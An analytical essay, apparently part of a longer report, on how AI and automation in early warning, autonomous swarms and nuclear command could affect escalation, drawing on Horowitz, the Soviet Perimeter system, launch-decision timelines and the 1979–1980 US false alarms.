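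The usual analogy is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged within minutes and then largely recovered. The two market regulators traced it to a program that an investment firm had set to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its selling rate at 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought many of these contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which increased the trading volume and made the first program sell faster. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and its price began to recover.

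Altmann and Sauer imagine a military equivalent in which two swarms face each other at close range during a severe crisis. The software has a split second to react to signs of attack, and one swarm mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame. It swerves or fires, and the other swarm detects the sudden movement and fires. Both sides now have losses, though neither government ordered an attack. Altmann and Sauer accept that this mechanism requires both sides to have similar weapons.

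The comparison with markets is too optimistic in one respect. An exchange can halt trading for everyone, and after the flash crash the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, but no authority can halt two rival militaries or reverse the sinking of a ship. The hotline between Washington and Moscow lets leaders talk, but it cannot stop machines already fighting. Horowitz has proposed an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which states would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy. This might make clashes less likely, but it would not interrupt one in progress.

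In another respect the comparison is too alarming. The programs in the flash crash could place trades themselves, whereas a nuclear order still has to pass through people. Drones also have to fly to their targets, which takes longer than sending a trade to an exchange. The analogy therefore supports the fear of a sudden conventional battle much better than the fear of a sudden nuclear war. After such a battle, leaders would still have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but they would already have lost forces and might not have a reliable account of who fired first.

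### Why small failures spread

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow gave a general explanation of such accidents based on two properties of systems, tight coupling and complexity. A system is tightly coupled if one event triggers the next and operators cannot pause the process or substitute another step. A chemical plant is tightly coupled, but a university is not, since it can hold a cancelled lecture the following week. A system is complex, in Perrow's sense, if its parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. He argued that serious accidents are "normal" in systems with both properties, meaning that they may be rare but no amount of care will eliminate them.

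One of Perrow's main cases was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They misjudged the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling. Perrow also doubted that adding safety devices would solve the problem, because each device is another part that can fail or interact with the rest.

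In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the history of American nuclear forces to test this theory against a more hopeful one, which holds that organisations can run dangerous technology safely if they put safety first, build in backups and learn from mistakes. He concluded that the American record fitted Perrow's theory better. The absence of an accidental nuclear war seemed to support the more hopeful theory, but Sagan found that there had been a series of close calls.

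In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which was connected to other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots had heard that there would be no drills, so they believed war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his headlights.

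The story can support either side. A guard's mistake hundreds of kilometres away nearly put nuclear weapons in the air, but it went no further because there was time to telephone Duluth and get a car to the runway, and because the pilots could see its headlights. An uncrewed aircraft would have needed a working communications link to receive the order to stop, and Altmann and Sauer report that advocates of autonomous weapons see not needing such a link as a benefit.

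### Whether militaries would let this happen

Horowitz asks why any military would take these risks. Armed forces test their equipment and want it to work, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. He reports that the difficulty of validating AI for critical systems is a major obstacle to the American military adopting it. Even Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that commanders have a reason to keep people in charge, because machines might attack their own side at high speed.

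Uncertainty may add to this caution. Horowitz's article *When Speed Kills* (2019) examined how autonomous weapons might affect deterrence. Its two main concerns are faster operations and weaker human control, according to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*. Grauer's summary in *Article Review 137* (2020) reports Horowitz's conclusion that speed could reward the side that strikes first in a crisis, but that leaders may hold back if they are unsure whether their own weapons will work or how the rival's will respond. This uncertainty restrains a leader who is deciding whether to attack, but it does not affect two swarms that are already facing each other.

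Johnson agrees that commanders should, in theory, resist giving machines too much authority, especially over nuclear weapons, but he argues that the fear of falling behind a rival could override this caution and lead governments to field systems before they are safe. Work's remark about less scrupulous competitors shows that a senior official took this pressure seriously. However, Work was describing a choice the Pentagon might face later, and neither he nor Johnson gives an example of a nuclear-armed state that knowingly fielded an unsafe system for this reason.

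A better reply to Horowitz is that a military can test its own swarm thoroughly but cannot test it against a rival's secret software. Altmann and Sauer argue that for this reason nobody can rehearse the encounter that matters most. The two booksellers could each have tested their own program and found no fault. Militaries could reduce the risk by keeping their machines further apart or making them wait before firing, but they would lose some of the speed they bought the machines for.

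Historical evidence supports the sceptics, though not decisively. Grauer reviewed a collection of essays on new military technology and endorsed its finding that dire predictions of arms races and sudden wars are unjustified. In one of the essays, Caitlin Talmadge studied Cold War advances in nuclear weapons, precision targeting and attacks on command systems. She found that technology rarely created pressure to escalate by itself and more often accelerated pressure that had political or military causes. This resembles Johnson's view of AI as a multiplier. But the Cold War cases cannot show how strong the multiplier would be today, because people made most of the decisions to fire then.

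## The view that the effect depends on how secure a state's retaliation is

If technology mostly strengthens pressures that already exist, the same software could be harmless in one country and dangerous in another. Horowitz argues that the difference depends mainly on second-strike capability. He thinks that the more a government trusts its forces to survive an attack and retaliate, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that let a crisis escalate at machine speed.

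In the blockade crisis, a government with submarines safely at sea has little reason to rush its response to the alert about the eleven launchers. A government whose few missiles are all at known bases could lose them within the hour, so it has more reason to want software that recognises an attack sooner and sends orders faster.

The reasoning is a comparison of benefits and risks. As a hypothetical example, an automated launch system might raise any state's chance of retaliating after a surprise attack to 95% and add the same small risk of an accidental launch wherever it is installed. A state that already had a 90% chance would gain five percentage points, while a state that had a 20% chance would gain 75. The weaker state may therefore accept a risk of accident that the stronger one would refuse.

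Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that an insecure state might automate early warning, put nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft that can stay out for long periods, let machines select more of the targets or adopt more automated launch procedures. Horowitz expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find such steps more tempting than the United States does. American planners chose to put a crew in the new B-21 bomber, while Vladimir Putin announced in 2018 that Russia was developing an uncrewed underwater vehicle, later named Poseidon, to carry a nuclear weapon.

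A state can lose confidence in its ability to retaliate even if its forces are as safe as before. Boulanin (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, warns that a state might adopt untested technology or change its nuclear doctrine merely because it believes a rival's AI could defeat its retaliation. Outsiders find software hard to assess, so they can easily overrate it. A rival could therefore do harm by claiming that it can track every launcher, even if the tracking doesn't work.

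### How trust in the software changes

A government's trust in its own software also matters. Horowitz describes three stages in the life of a technology, based on the gap between how well people think it works and how well it does.

In the first stage, people expect too much of the technology. If it fails badly enough in trials, the military never fields it and little harm follows. If the military does field it, operators may trust it where they should not, and leaders may take risks in a crisis because they overrate what their surveillance can detect. Horowitz considers this the most dangerous stage for strategic stability.

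Disappointment then produces a trust gap, in which the technology keeps improving but people rely on it less than they should. Horowitz's example is the Union Army in the American Civil War, whose leading generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loading and repeating ones. In nuclear warning, a trust gap could lead officers to ignore software that would have helped them spot a false alarm. With more experience, people's beliefs catch up with the technology's performance in the last stage, which Horowitz calls calibration.

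The model leads to the odd prediction that a moderate pace of progress is the most dangerous, because it produces software that is impressive enough to deploy but still has serious faults. Rapid progress could shorten the period in which militaries rely on such software, and very slow progress would keep it out of service.

Horowitz presents the stages as a rough guide. Some technologies, such as DVD players, improved steadily without a period of inflated expectations, and early accidents can turn an organisation against a technology altogether. He also thinks a little too much distrust may be useful in missile warning, because it protects against automation bias.

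Calibration may be harder to reach in nuclear warning than the model implies. Generals could learn about repeating rifles by watching them in battle, but nobody can observe how warning software performs in a real nuclear attack. Horowitz notes that engineers would have to train it on simulated data. Operators can learn how often the software raises false alarms, but not how often it would miss an attack. After years of uneventful service, a military could believe it was calibrated even though the software had never been tested on a real attack.

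The existing cases are old, secret or hypothetical, and Horowitz admits that the evidence can hardly support even a weak empirical claim. He leaves the link between second-strike confidence and automation for future research to test.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Perimeter system is the most useful historical case. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from interviews that former Soviet officers and officials gave in the early 1990s. Horowitz and colleagues summarise these interviews.

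In these accounts, Soviet commanders would switch Perimeter on during a crisis. Its sensors would then monitor for the light, radiation, ground tremors and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If they detected one, the system would check whether it could still communicate with the General Staff. If no order to halt arrived within a set time, which the accounts put at between about 15 minutes and an hour, it would pass launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker. They would launch rockets that flew over the country and transmitted launch codes to the missile silos. A person would still take the final step, but that person would be a duty officer rather than a national leader.

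The witnesses disagree about whether the system ever entered service. Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general, and Vitalii Kataev both said it was active but did not make clear how much of it was automatic. Andrian Danilevich, another retired general, and Viktor Surikov said that the Soviet Union had investigated such a system, and possibly developed it, but had never deployed it. Danilevich and Surikov may have meant a fully automatic version without duty officers, in which case all four could be right.

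Soviet leaders also kept Perimeter secret from the United States, which is puzzling if it was meant to deter an American attack. Former Soviet officers say it was meant to influence their own leaders. Without it, a leader who received an unclear warning of American missiles could fire on evidence that might be false, or wait and perhaps die before giving the order. With the system switched on, the leader had less reason to fire early, because retaliation would follow if the attack proved real.

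This explanation fits the design of Perimeter, whose automation was meant to buy time. The system responded to explosions, so a false satellite alert like the one Petrov received could not have triggered it.

Perimeter therefore supports only part of Horowitz's view. A government that feared for its ability to retaliate did turn to automation, as he would predict, but this automation may have made its leaders less likely to fire early. However, the former officers' testimony describes the system's purpose and cannot establish that any Soviet leader would have stayed calmer because of it. Perimeter's secrecy also created a danger. If the United States had tried to prevent retaliation by destroying Soviet command posts with nuclear weapons, it would have created the conditions that activated the system without knowing it.

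The United States also automated part of its nuclear command. From 1968, its Strategic Air Command had a system that, once a person had started it, could send a launch message to forces in the field even if an attack then destroyed the command centres. Horowitz's prediction covers only *dangerous* automation, but he doesn't say how to tell which systems are dangerous. Without such a test, it would be easy to call similar systems dangerous only when insecure states have them.

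### A proposal for an American dead hand

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States might need its own automated system, based on AI. They worried that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones could leave a president too few minutes to respond before an attack crippled the command system. If a rival knew that retaliation would follow anyway, it would have less reason to attack.

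In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) set out the general objections to automating nuclear launch. The software might mistake a harmless event for an attack, and operators might defer to it or have no time to correct it. An enemy might also hack it to block retaliation or provoke a launch. Schwartz and Horowitz cite wargames in which many players who could exploit a weakness in a rival's nuclear command chose to do so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with such an advantage launched a nuclear attack.

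The risk of a mistaken launch depends heavily on what triggers the system. A false alarm is much less likely to trigger a system that waits for nuclear explosions, as Perimeter did, than one that acts on reports of missiles in flight. But waiting would not help if the attack destroyed the system or its links to the forces, and fear of such damage prompted the proposal. An automated system that deals more fully with the problem of short warning therefore depends more on that warning being accurate.

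The proposal fits Horowitz's view better than it first appears to. The United States has one of the world's most secure nuclear forces, but Lowther and McGiffin worried that the order to use it might never get out. Wohlstetter had treated the survival of the weapons and the delivery of the order as separate requirements, and a government can be sure of one and doubt the other. Officials in the same government can also disagree about both. The American government has kept humans in control, as Horowitz would expect if most of its officials trust their forces more than Lowther and McGiffin did.

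### China and the fear of a missed attack

Warning officers in Washington worry most about a false positive, but according to work by Saalman cited by Horowitz and colleagues, their Chinese counterparts worry more about a false negative. Chinese officials fear a sudden attack by fast, hard-to-detect weapons and doubt that their warning systems would pick it up in time. China is investing in AI decision-support systems partly to recognise such an attack sooner.

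This is the pattern to expect if Horowitz is right, and by Schelling's reasoning its drawback is more false alarms. Better software can reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, but a government that mainly fears missing an attack may use the improvement to make its system more sensitive.

Saalman published this finding in 2018, and China's forces have changed since. Beijing's plans of November 2025 for early warning and rapid response suggest that the fear of failing to detect an attack still shapes what China buys. The US Defense Department has reported for several years that China is moving at least part of its force towards launch on warning. But China typically stores its warheads separately from its missiles in peacetime, and missiles kept this way cannot be launched within minutes of an alarm. The danger from a false alarm would therefore be greatest with any missiles that China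 keeps armed and ready.

China is also enlarging its arsenal, which makes it a good test of the theory. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that larger arsenals might reduce the need for riskier uses of AI. If so, China should become less interested in those uses as its force grows. If it builds a large, survivable force and still automates its response to warning, second-strike confidence will look like a weaker explanation.

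### Other explanations for the same choices

Russia fits this view poorly. It has a very large nuclear arsenal, so Horowitz explains its interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons by its conventional weakness against the United States, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. This explanation is plausible, but it does not rely on Russia doubting its ability to retaliate.

Horowitz also considers whether the type of government matters, since an autocrat who distrusts his officers may prefer a machine that cannot refuse an order or join a coup. Both explanations predict risky automation in Russia and North Korea, so we cannot use those countries to tell which is right. A better test would be a democracy with a vulnerable force or an autocracy with a secure one. India is a democracy with a much smaller arsenal than America's, but it discloses too little about AI in its nuclear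 forces to provide that test.

Another explanation is doctrine. In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) argues that AI's effect depends on how a government understands deterrence. The Russian word usually translated as deterrence, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "holding back", and Russian doctrine includes early, active steps to restrain an opponent as well as threats to retaliate. Software built on that understanding might interpret an American signal differently from American software, even if both countries' missiles were equally secure from attack. Her study is conceptual, and she makes no claim about what AI Russia uses in nuclear decision-making. She does find a Russian consensus that people should keep full control, alongside a debate about automating parts of early warning and command.

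### Automation as a threat

Horowitz assumes that states automate mainly because they fear being attacked. In later experiments, he and Schwartz examine a different motive, frightening a rival into giving way.

A nuclear threat over a limited prize is hard to believe when the other side can retaliate. Protecting the threatening state's own missiles better doesn't solve this, because the doubt comes from the damage its opponent can do in return. The situation is usually compared to chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. Handing the launch decision to a machine might work in the same way, since the machine would carry out the threat even if the result were disastrous.

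Schwartz and Horowitz tested this on three groups of people in Britain and registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. The participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the first version, Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces but did not mention nuclear weapons. In two later versions, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO used them. Putin kept control of the launch in one of these, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected the missiles or aircraft.

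The first study, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the public. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 and left out a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. In October 2024, 117 Members of Parliament read both nuclear threats in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the one Putin controlled.

| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public | About 1,060 members of the public | 117 MPs |
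|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seemed more likely if NATO defied Putin | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference (0.6 points) |
| People were less willing to defy him | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Accidental nuclear use seemed more likely | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No clear difference (1.6 points) |

The results do not fully match the theory, which says that automation should make people back down because it makes the threat more believable. The second public sample found the automated threat more believable but was not clearly less willing to defy it. The MPs were less willing to defy it, even though they found it no more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought it easier to explain to voters why they had backed down. Both explanations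 are reasonable, but the experiments did not test them. The result for MPs also comes from a small sample, and the difference was only 0.18 points on the original seven-point scale.

Much of the effect came from making the threat explicit. In the first study, 35% of participants thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the vague warning, and 56% thought so after an explicit nuclear threat. A leader could achieve that increase without giving any decision to a machine. Explicit threats also increased public support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament, so the threatening state might end up facing a better-armed opponent.

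The experiments measured how the targets of a threat would react, not whether any leader would automate a launch. Leaders' reluctance to give up control over escalation is a good reason to doubt that one would. Still, a state could gain from automating even if its forces are not vulnerable. A state confident in its retaliation has little defensive reason to automate, but it may still want its threats believed. Horowitz's view needs to account for this.

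The Soviet Union could keep Perimeter secret because the system was meant to reassure its own leaders, whereas a government that automates to coerce a rival has to prove to the rival that it has done so. In the experiments, participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a real government would struggle to supply such proof, because the automation is in software that its rival cannot see.

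## Whether earlier detection gives leaders more time

All three views depend on how much time a machine can save. Once missiles are in the air, arithmetic settles most of that question. Decision time is what remains of the flight after officers have detected the launch, worked out what it is and reached the leader, and after setting aside the minutes needed to carry out an order:

*decision time = flight time − (sensing + classifying + confirming + convening + transmitting and executing)*

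This calculation matters only to a government that wants to be able to launch on warning, because one prepared to absorb the attack and retaliate later does not have to decide before the attack lands.

### A time budget for the American president

The most detailed public estimate is in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), in which a former missile launch officer traces a Russian attack minute by minute. An infrared satellite detects the rockets' heat about one minute after launch. By the fourth minute, warning teams must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that North America is under threat. Officers spend up to five more minutes notifying the president and getting advisers on the line, and the head of Strategic Command then has about a minute to explain the options. The president can deliberate from the tenth minute to the seventeenth. The Pentagon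 then checks the president's identity and sends the order, crews verify it, and the missiles leave their silos between the 22nd and 27th minutes. The first Russian warheads land between the 27th and the 30th.

Missiles fired from a submarine near the coast might arrive in half the time missiles launched from Russia would take, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021). The table applies Blair's staff times to both attacks and uses his earliest impact time for the submarine attack.

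| Minutes | Missile from Russia | Submarine missile near the coast | What software could save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 27 | 15 | Nothing |
| Sensing | −1 | −1 | Very little |
| Classifying | −3 | −3 | Most of it |
| Convening and briefing | −6 | −6 | A little |
| Sending and checking the order | −5 | −5 | A little |
| Firing the silo missiles | −5 | −5 | Nothing |
| **Left for the president** | **7** | **−5** | |

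The table has no row for confirmation because in Blair's timeline it happens while the president is deliberating. The negative number means the United States could not fire all its silo missiles in time without skipping steps. Even if software eliminated the time spent classifying and halved the time spent convening, the president would have one minute. The second column is rough because a missile that reaches Washington in 15 minutes would take longer to reach silos in Montana or North Dakota. But a strike on Washington could kill the president before the order went out.

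Other estimates of how long the president would have to decide during an attack from Russia differ widely, and none is an official timetable. NTI estimates that the president would have two or three minutes at best, while the Congressional Research Service reports that analysts expect less than ten. Brown and Lewis cite at most twelve in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*.

Software can help least in the stages that depend on people and rockets. It can call the advisers and draft the briefing, but it cannot make people answer, and Blair notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join in time, both in exercises and in real events. The launch order is already shorter than a tweet. A 1975 RAND report in a collection from the National Security Archive (2019) estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Blair estimated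 in 2019 that five minutes would pass before the first missile left its silo. The two figures measure slightly different things, but they are not evidence that 44 years of faster computers have shortened this stage much.

### Why radar confirmation cannot come sooner

American warning officers want a second sensor that works on a different physical principle to confirm a satellite's report, a practice known as dual phenomenology. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, bases his description of it on a 2011 Strategic Command instruction that newer rules may have replaced.

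The second sensor is usually a ground radar. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a distant missile until it has climbed high enough. This geometry means a radar cannot detect a missile 3,400 km away until the missile is just over 1,000 km up, while at 1,600 km away an altitude of about 200 km is enough. Blair expects American radars to detect missiles from Russia between the tenth and fifteenth minutes. Until then a computer has no echo to process, however fast it is. A radar closer to the missile's path can detect it sooner, and the United States has warning radars in Greenland and Britain as well as at home.

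Suppose software cuts the time for classification from three minutes to one. The president can then start deliberating at the eighth minute instead of the tenth, and has nine minutes to decide instead of seven. But radar confirmation still arrives between the tenth and fifteenth minutes, two to seven minutes before the deadline. The two extra minutes come when the only evidence is from satellites. Staff could use them to check for a scheduled test or to call Moscow, but a president who insists on radar confirmation gets no extra time after it arrives.

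Officials could save more time by not waiting for radar to confirm a satellite warning. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, find that Chinese military researchers want to combine data from several sensors into a single assessment, partly to identify missiles faster. That assessment may not show whether the radar agreed with the satellite, and operators short of time might accept it in place of two separate reports. Richter and Tom cannot establish whether China requires two sensors to agree, but they note that a Chinese missile-force research director won praise in 2025 for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

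### Who gets the saved minutes

A rival can take away far more time than the two minutes saved by faster classification. Firing from a submarine near the coast instead of from Russia takes away twelve minutes. A missile on a flatter path also arrives sooner and stays below the radar's horizon for longer. Blair expects stealthy Russian cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast to escape detection for their whole flight, in which case faster classification would save no time.

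Some strategists expect that if better warning lets a government fire its missiles before they are hit, a rival that hopes to destroy them will buy weapons that arrive sooner. The history in the National Security Archive's collection instead shows faster weapons pushing a government towards faster launch. A 1968 history of the US Strategic Air Command suggested that firing on warning was the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles that might hit American silos. Launch on warning later entered the American war plan under Presidents Carter and Reagan. It is harder to show that better software pushes rivals towards faster weapons, because submarines could threaten coastal targets long before machine learning, and states also buy fast missiles to get past defences.

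The leader's own staff may use up the time too. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, call the hope of gaining time from AI warning an illusion. Even a system that is right on average can be wrong in a given case, and a mistake could start a nuclear war, so staff have to check its output. Because nobody can easily see how the system reached its answer, checking may take more time than the system saved. This is a serious objection, but "illusion" is too strong. Amoroso and colleagues do not time any checks, and staff could do some of them while others are still getting advisers on the line. Horowitz raises a different possibility, that a military which fully trusts its software might use the efficiency to employ fewer watch officers, leaving fewer people to doubt an alarm.

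Hayes's account of the 2011 instruction shows how militaries trade accuracy for speed when flight times are short. For short-range missiles aimed at troops in a region, commanders chose "assured" warning, which reports launches as fast as possible even though this means more false reports. In peacetime, operators of that regional system had to take two separate actions to release a warning, to guard against accidental releases, but in a crisis a site commander could reduce this to one. Warning of an attack on North America had much stricter standards.

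A government can also use earlier warning to adopt a new posture, as China appears to be doing. According to the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. These times are close to Blair's figures for the United States. The satellites would support China's move towards launch on warning, which the Pentagon calls "early warning counterstrike". China has probably loaded more than 100 silos with missiles suited to this posture, and in December 2024 it fired several long-range missiles in quick succession from a training centre.

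Earlier detection would give Chinese leaders a new deadline, although some Chinese analysts whom Richter and Tom cite expect AI in early warning to give leaders more time. A Chinese leader who could not launch on warning had no reason to decide before the warheads landed. Once the satellites, radars and silos are ready, the same leader can launch within half an hour. Commanders may say that the missiles will be lost otherwise, though the leader could still wait.

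### How policy sets the deadline

The American deadline is also partly a choice. According to a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a president can always hold fire and keep gathering information, though this may sometimes leave the country worse off. In Blair's timeline, American submarines begin launching 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when Russian warheads are already landing. The rush is therefore mainly to save the silo missiles and to send orders while the command system still works.

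Brown and Lewis propose changing the president's instructions to the military. Planners would assume that the United States waits days or longer before retaliating, and forces would practise this delay. This would give leaders far more time than any classifier could. In 2013 the Obama administration took a partial step in this direction by telling the Pentagon to look for ways to rely less on launching under attack while keeping the ability to do it.

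Critics reply that the option to launch quickly has value even if no president ever uses it. *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, in War on the Rocks, argues that the option helps silo missiles survive and discourages an enemy from trying to destroy them. A long-standing objection to taking missiles off alert is that both sides might race to put them back on alert in a crisis. Brown and Lewis agree that this is a danger, so their plan leaves missiles on alert and changes only what the president expects to do with them. The plan depends on trust that enough submarines and communications links would survive. This fits Horowitz's view that secure retaliation matters most, because a government without it would gain little from being allowed to wait.

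### Warning before a launch

Reconnaissance can give leaders much more time if it detects preparations before a launch. One day of notice is 1,440 minutes, or 720 times the two minutes gained by faster classification. In the blockade crisis, finding the launchers outside their garrison could give the leader days to call the rival or send bombers to safer bases. But the leader gets this time only if the rival's preparations are visible and analysts judge them correctly.

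Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows that a government can have months of warning and still fail to prevent a war. In early November 2021, President Biden sent the CIA director, William Burns, to Moscow to warn Russian leaders that the United States could see their preparations. Biden said publicly on 18 February 2022 that he was convinced Vladimir Putin had decided to invade, and Russian forces attacked six days later. The United States and its allies had used those months to prepare sanctions, send weapons to Ukraine and publish intelligence about Russian plans, but this did not change Putin's decision. Several European governments knew of the same build-up but doubted that he would attack, so their disagreement with Washington was about his intentions rather than the number of troops.

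Russia's invasion of Ukraine is limited evidence against the optimists, because they mainly hope to prevent wars that neither side wants, and Putin chose this one. A frightened rival moving its launchers as a precaution might stand down after a phone call, but a government set on invasion would not.

AI might help with forecasts of this kind, though there is little evidence so far that it can. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, reviewed three years of research and interviewed government officials and outside experts. They found no AI system that could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. Wars and coups are rare and records of them are patchy, which leaves few good examples for training software. Much also depends on individual leaders, who may act on impulse or hide their plans even from good spies. Balakrishnan and colleagues saw more promise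 in using AI to track signs of rising risk and to work out what might follow a shock. The second use could help a leader who has just learned that launchers have moved.

AI models have improved greatly since that study appeared in April 2025, so its assessment of the systems may be out of date. The two obstacles are likely to last longer because neither comes from a weakness in the models.

Companies make stronger claims. Stanley McChrystal, a retired American general who advises the software firm Rhombus Power, wrote that the firm had predicted the invasion of Ukraine better than the US national security establishment, according to The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*. The magazine also reports that the firm's system made about 32,000 predictions in 2023 and got 25,000 right, or 78%. That percentage means little unless we know how hard the predictions were, since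 a forecast that a quiet border will stay quiet is nearly always correct. Rhombus officials also say that they helped to calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not the nuclear preparation it might have seemed. That would be the benefit that optimists expect, but so far the claim rests on the company's own account.

More time before a launch also gives a leader more chances to attack. American officials use the phrase "left of launch" for stopping missiles before they take off, whether by cyberattack, sabotage or air strike. The New Republic, which is openly critical of these plans, warns that detailed AI-assisted intelligence could make such attacks easier to order. Three days' notice that launchers have left their garrison gives a leader time to negotiate, but also time to plan an air strike on the launchers.

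### Faster targeting in conventional war

Recent conventional wars offer some evidence of what militaries do with saved time. The American military uses the Maven Smart System, which according to RSIS combines sensor data, detects and tracks objects and supports commanders' decisions. Citing press reports, Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that American forces used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets in the 2026 war against Iran, which greatly reduced targeting time. She gives the strike on an elementary school in Minab on 28 February, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without properly checking the underlying intelligence. The example does not show how much the speed of the process contributed.

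Amoroso and colleagues cite press investigations of Israeli operations in Gaza, in which anonymous Israeli sources described software that increased the number of targets produced from 50 a year to 100 a day. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. A source in the targeting division said superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. If these accounts are accurate, the military used the faster software to find more targets and gave reviewers no extra time to consider each one. Amoroso and colleagues call this induced scarcity because commanders created the time pressure. In nuclear warning, by contrast, much of the pressure comes from the missile's flight time.

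These cases are a poor guide to how a president would decide on nuclear use. The militaries wanted to strike many targets, so they had a reason to use the time they saved to strike more of them. A president facing a nuclear warning has one decision to make and good reason to hope that the alarm is false. The cases are more relevant to the analysts who would examine the eleven launchers, because their work resembles ordinary targeting. Software that flags a hundred suspicious vehicles a day instead of one a week could leave them less time to examine each, even if any launch were still days away.

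## Whether machines can tell an attack from a false alarm

Extra minutes do little to help a leader if the warning is wrong. Historians have enough evidence from four false alarms between 1979 and 1995 to work out what failed, how long officials had to decide and how they discovered the mistake.

### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979 American warning screens showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way, according to the National Security Archive. The Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that technicians were testing the warning computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and its output somehow reached the live displays. Press reports had instead blamed a NORAD employee for loading a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though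 the president was not aboard. Missiles from the Soviet Union would have taken about half an hour to arrive. Officers checked the raw satellite data, which showed no launches, and by the Union of Concerned Scientists' account they determined within six minutes that the alarm was false.

A 46-cent computer chip caused the false alarm of 3 June 1980. At about 2:26 a.m. a display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Missiles from a submarine near the coast could land within about 15 minutes, so the duty controller quickly sent bomber crews to start their engines. Two US senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), explained the fault in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. To check its lines to the other command posts, NORAD constantly sent them messages in the format of a real attack warning, with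 zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty chip randomly turned some of the zeros into twos.

Officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. No satellite or radar had detected a launch, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts saw different numbers. An airborne command post in the Pacific still took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat, because the alert procedure was already under way. When NORAD ran the same equipment three days later to find the fault, the error came back and the bomber crews started their engines again.

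One of these alarms woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning. According to Robert Gates, a former CIA director, Brzezinski's military assistant first reported 250 missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when he learned that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dated the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour fits the June alarm. The figure of 2,200 also fits, because the faulty chip produced twos and zeros, but the figure of 250 does not.

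The sensors were right during both American alarms, so better software for recognising missiles would not have prevented either one. NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other command posts, so it added a display that showed this and programs that checked outgoing messages against the original data. According to the GAO, Congress's auditor, fixing the chip, the test procedures and a test facility cost over $16 million.

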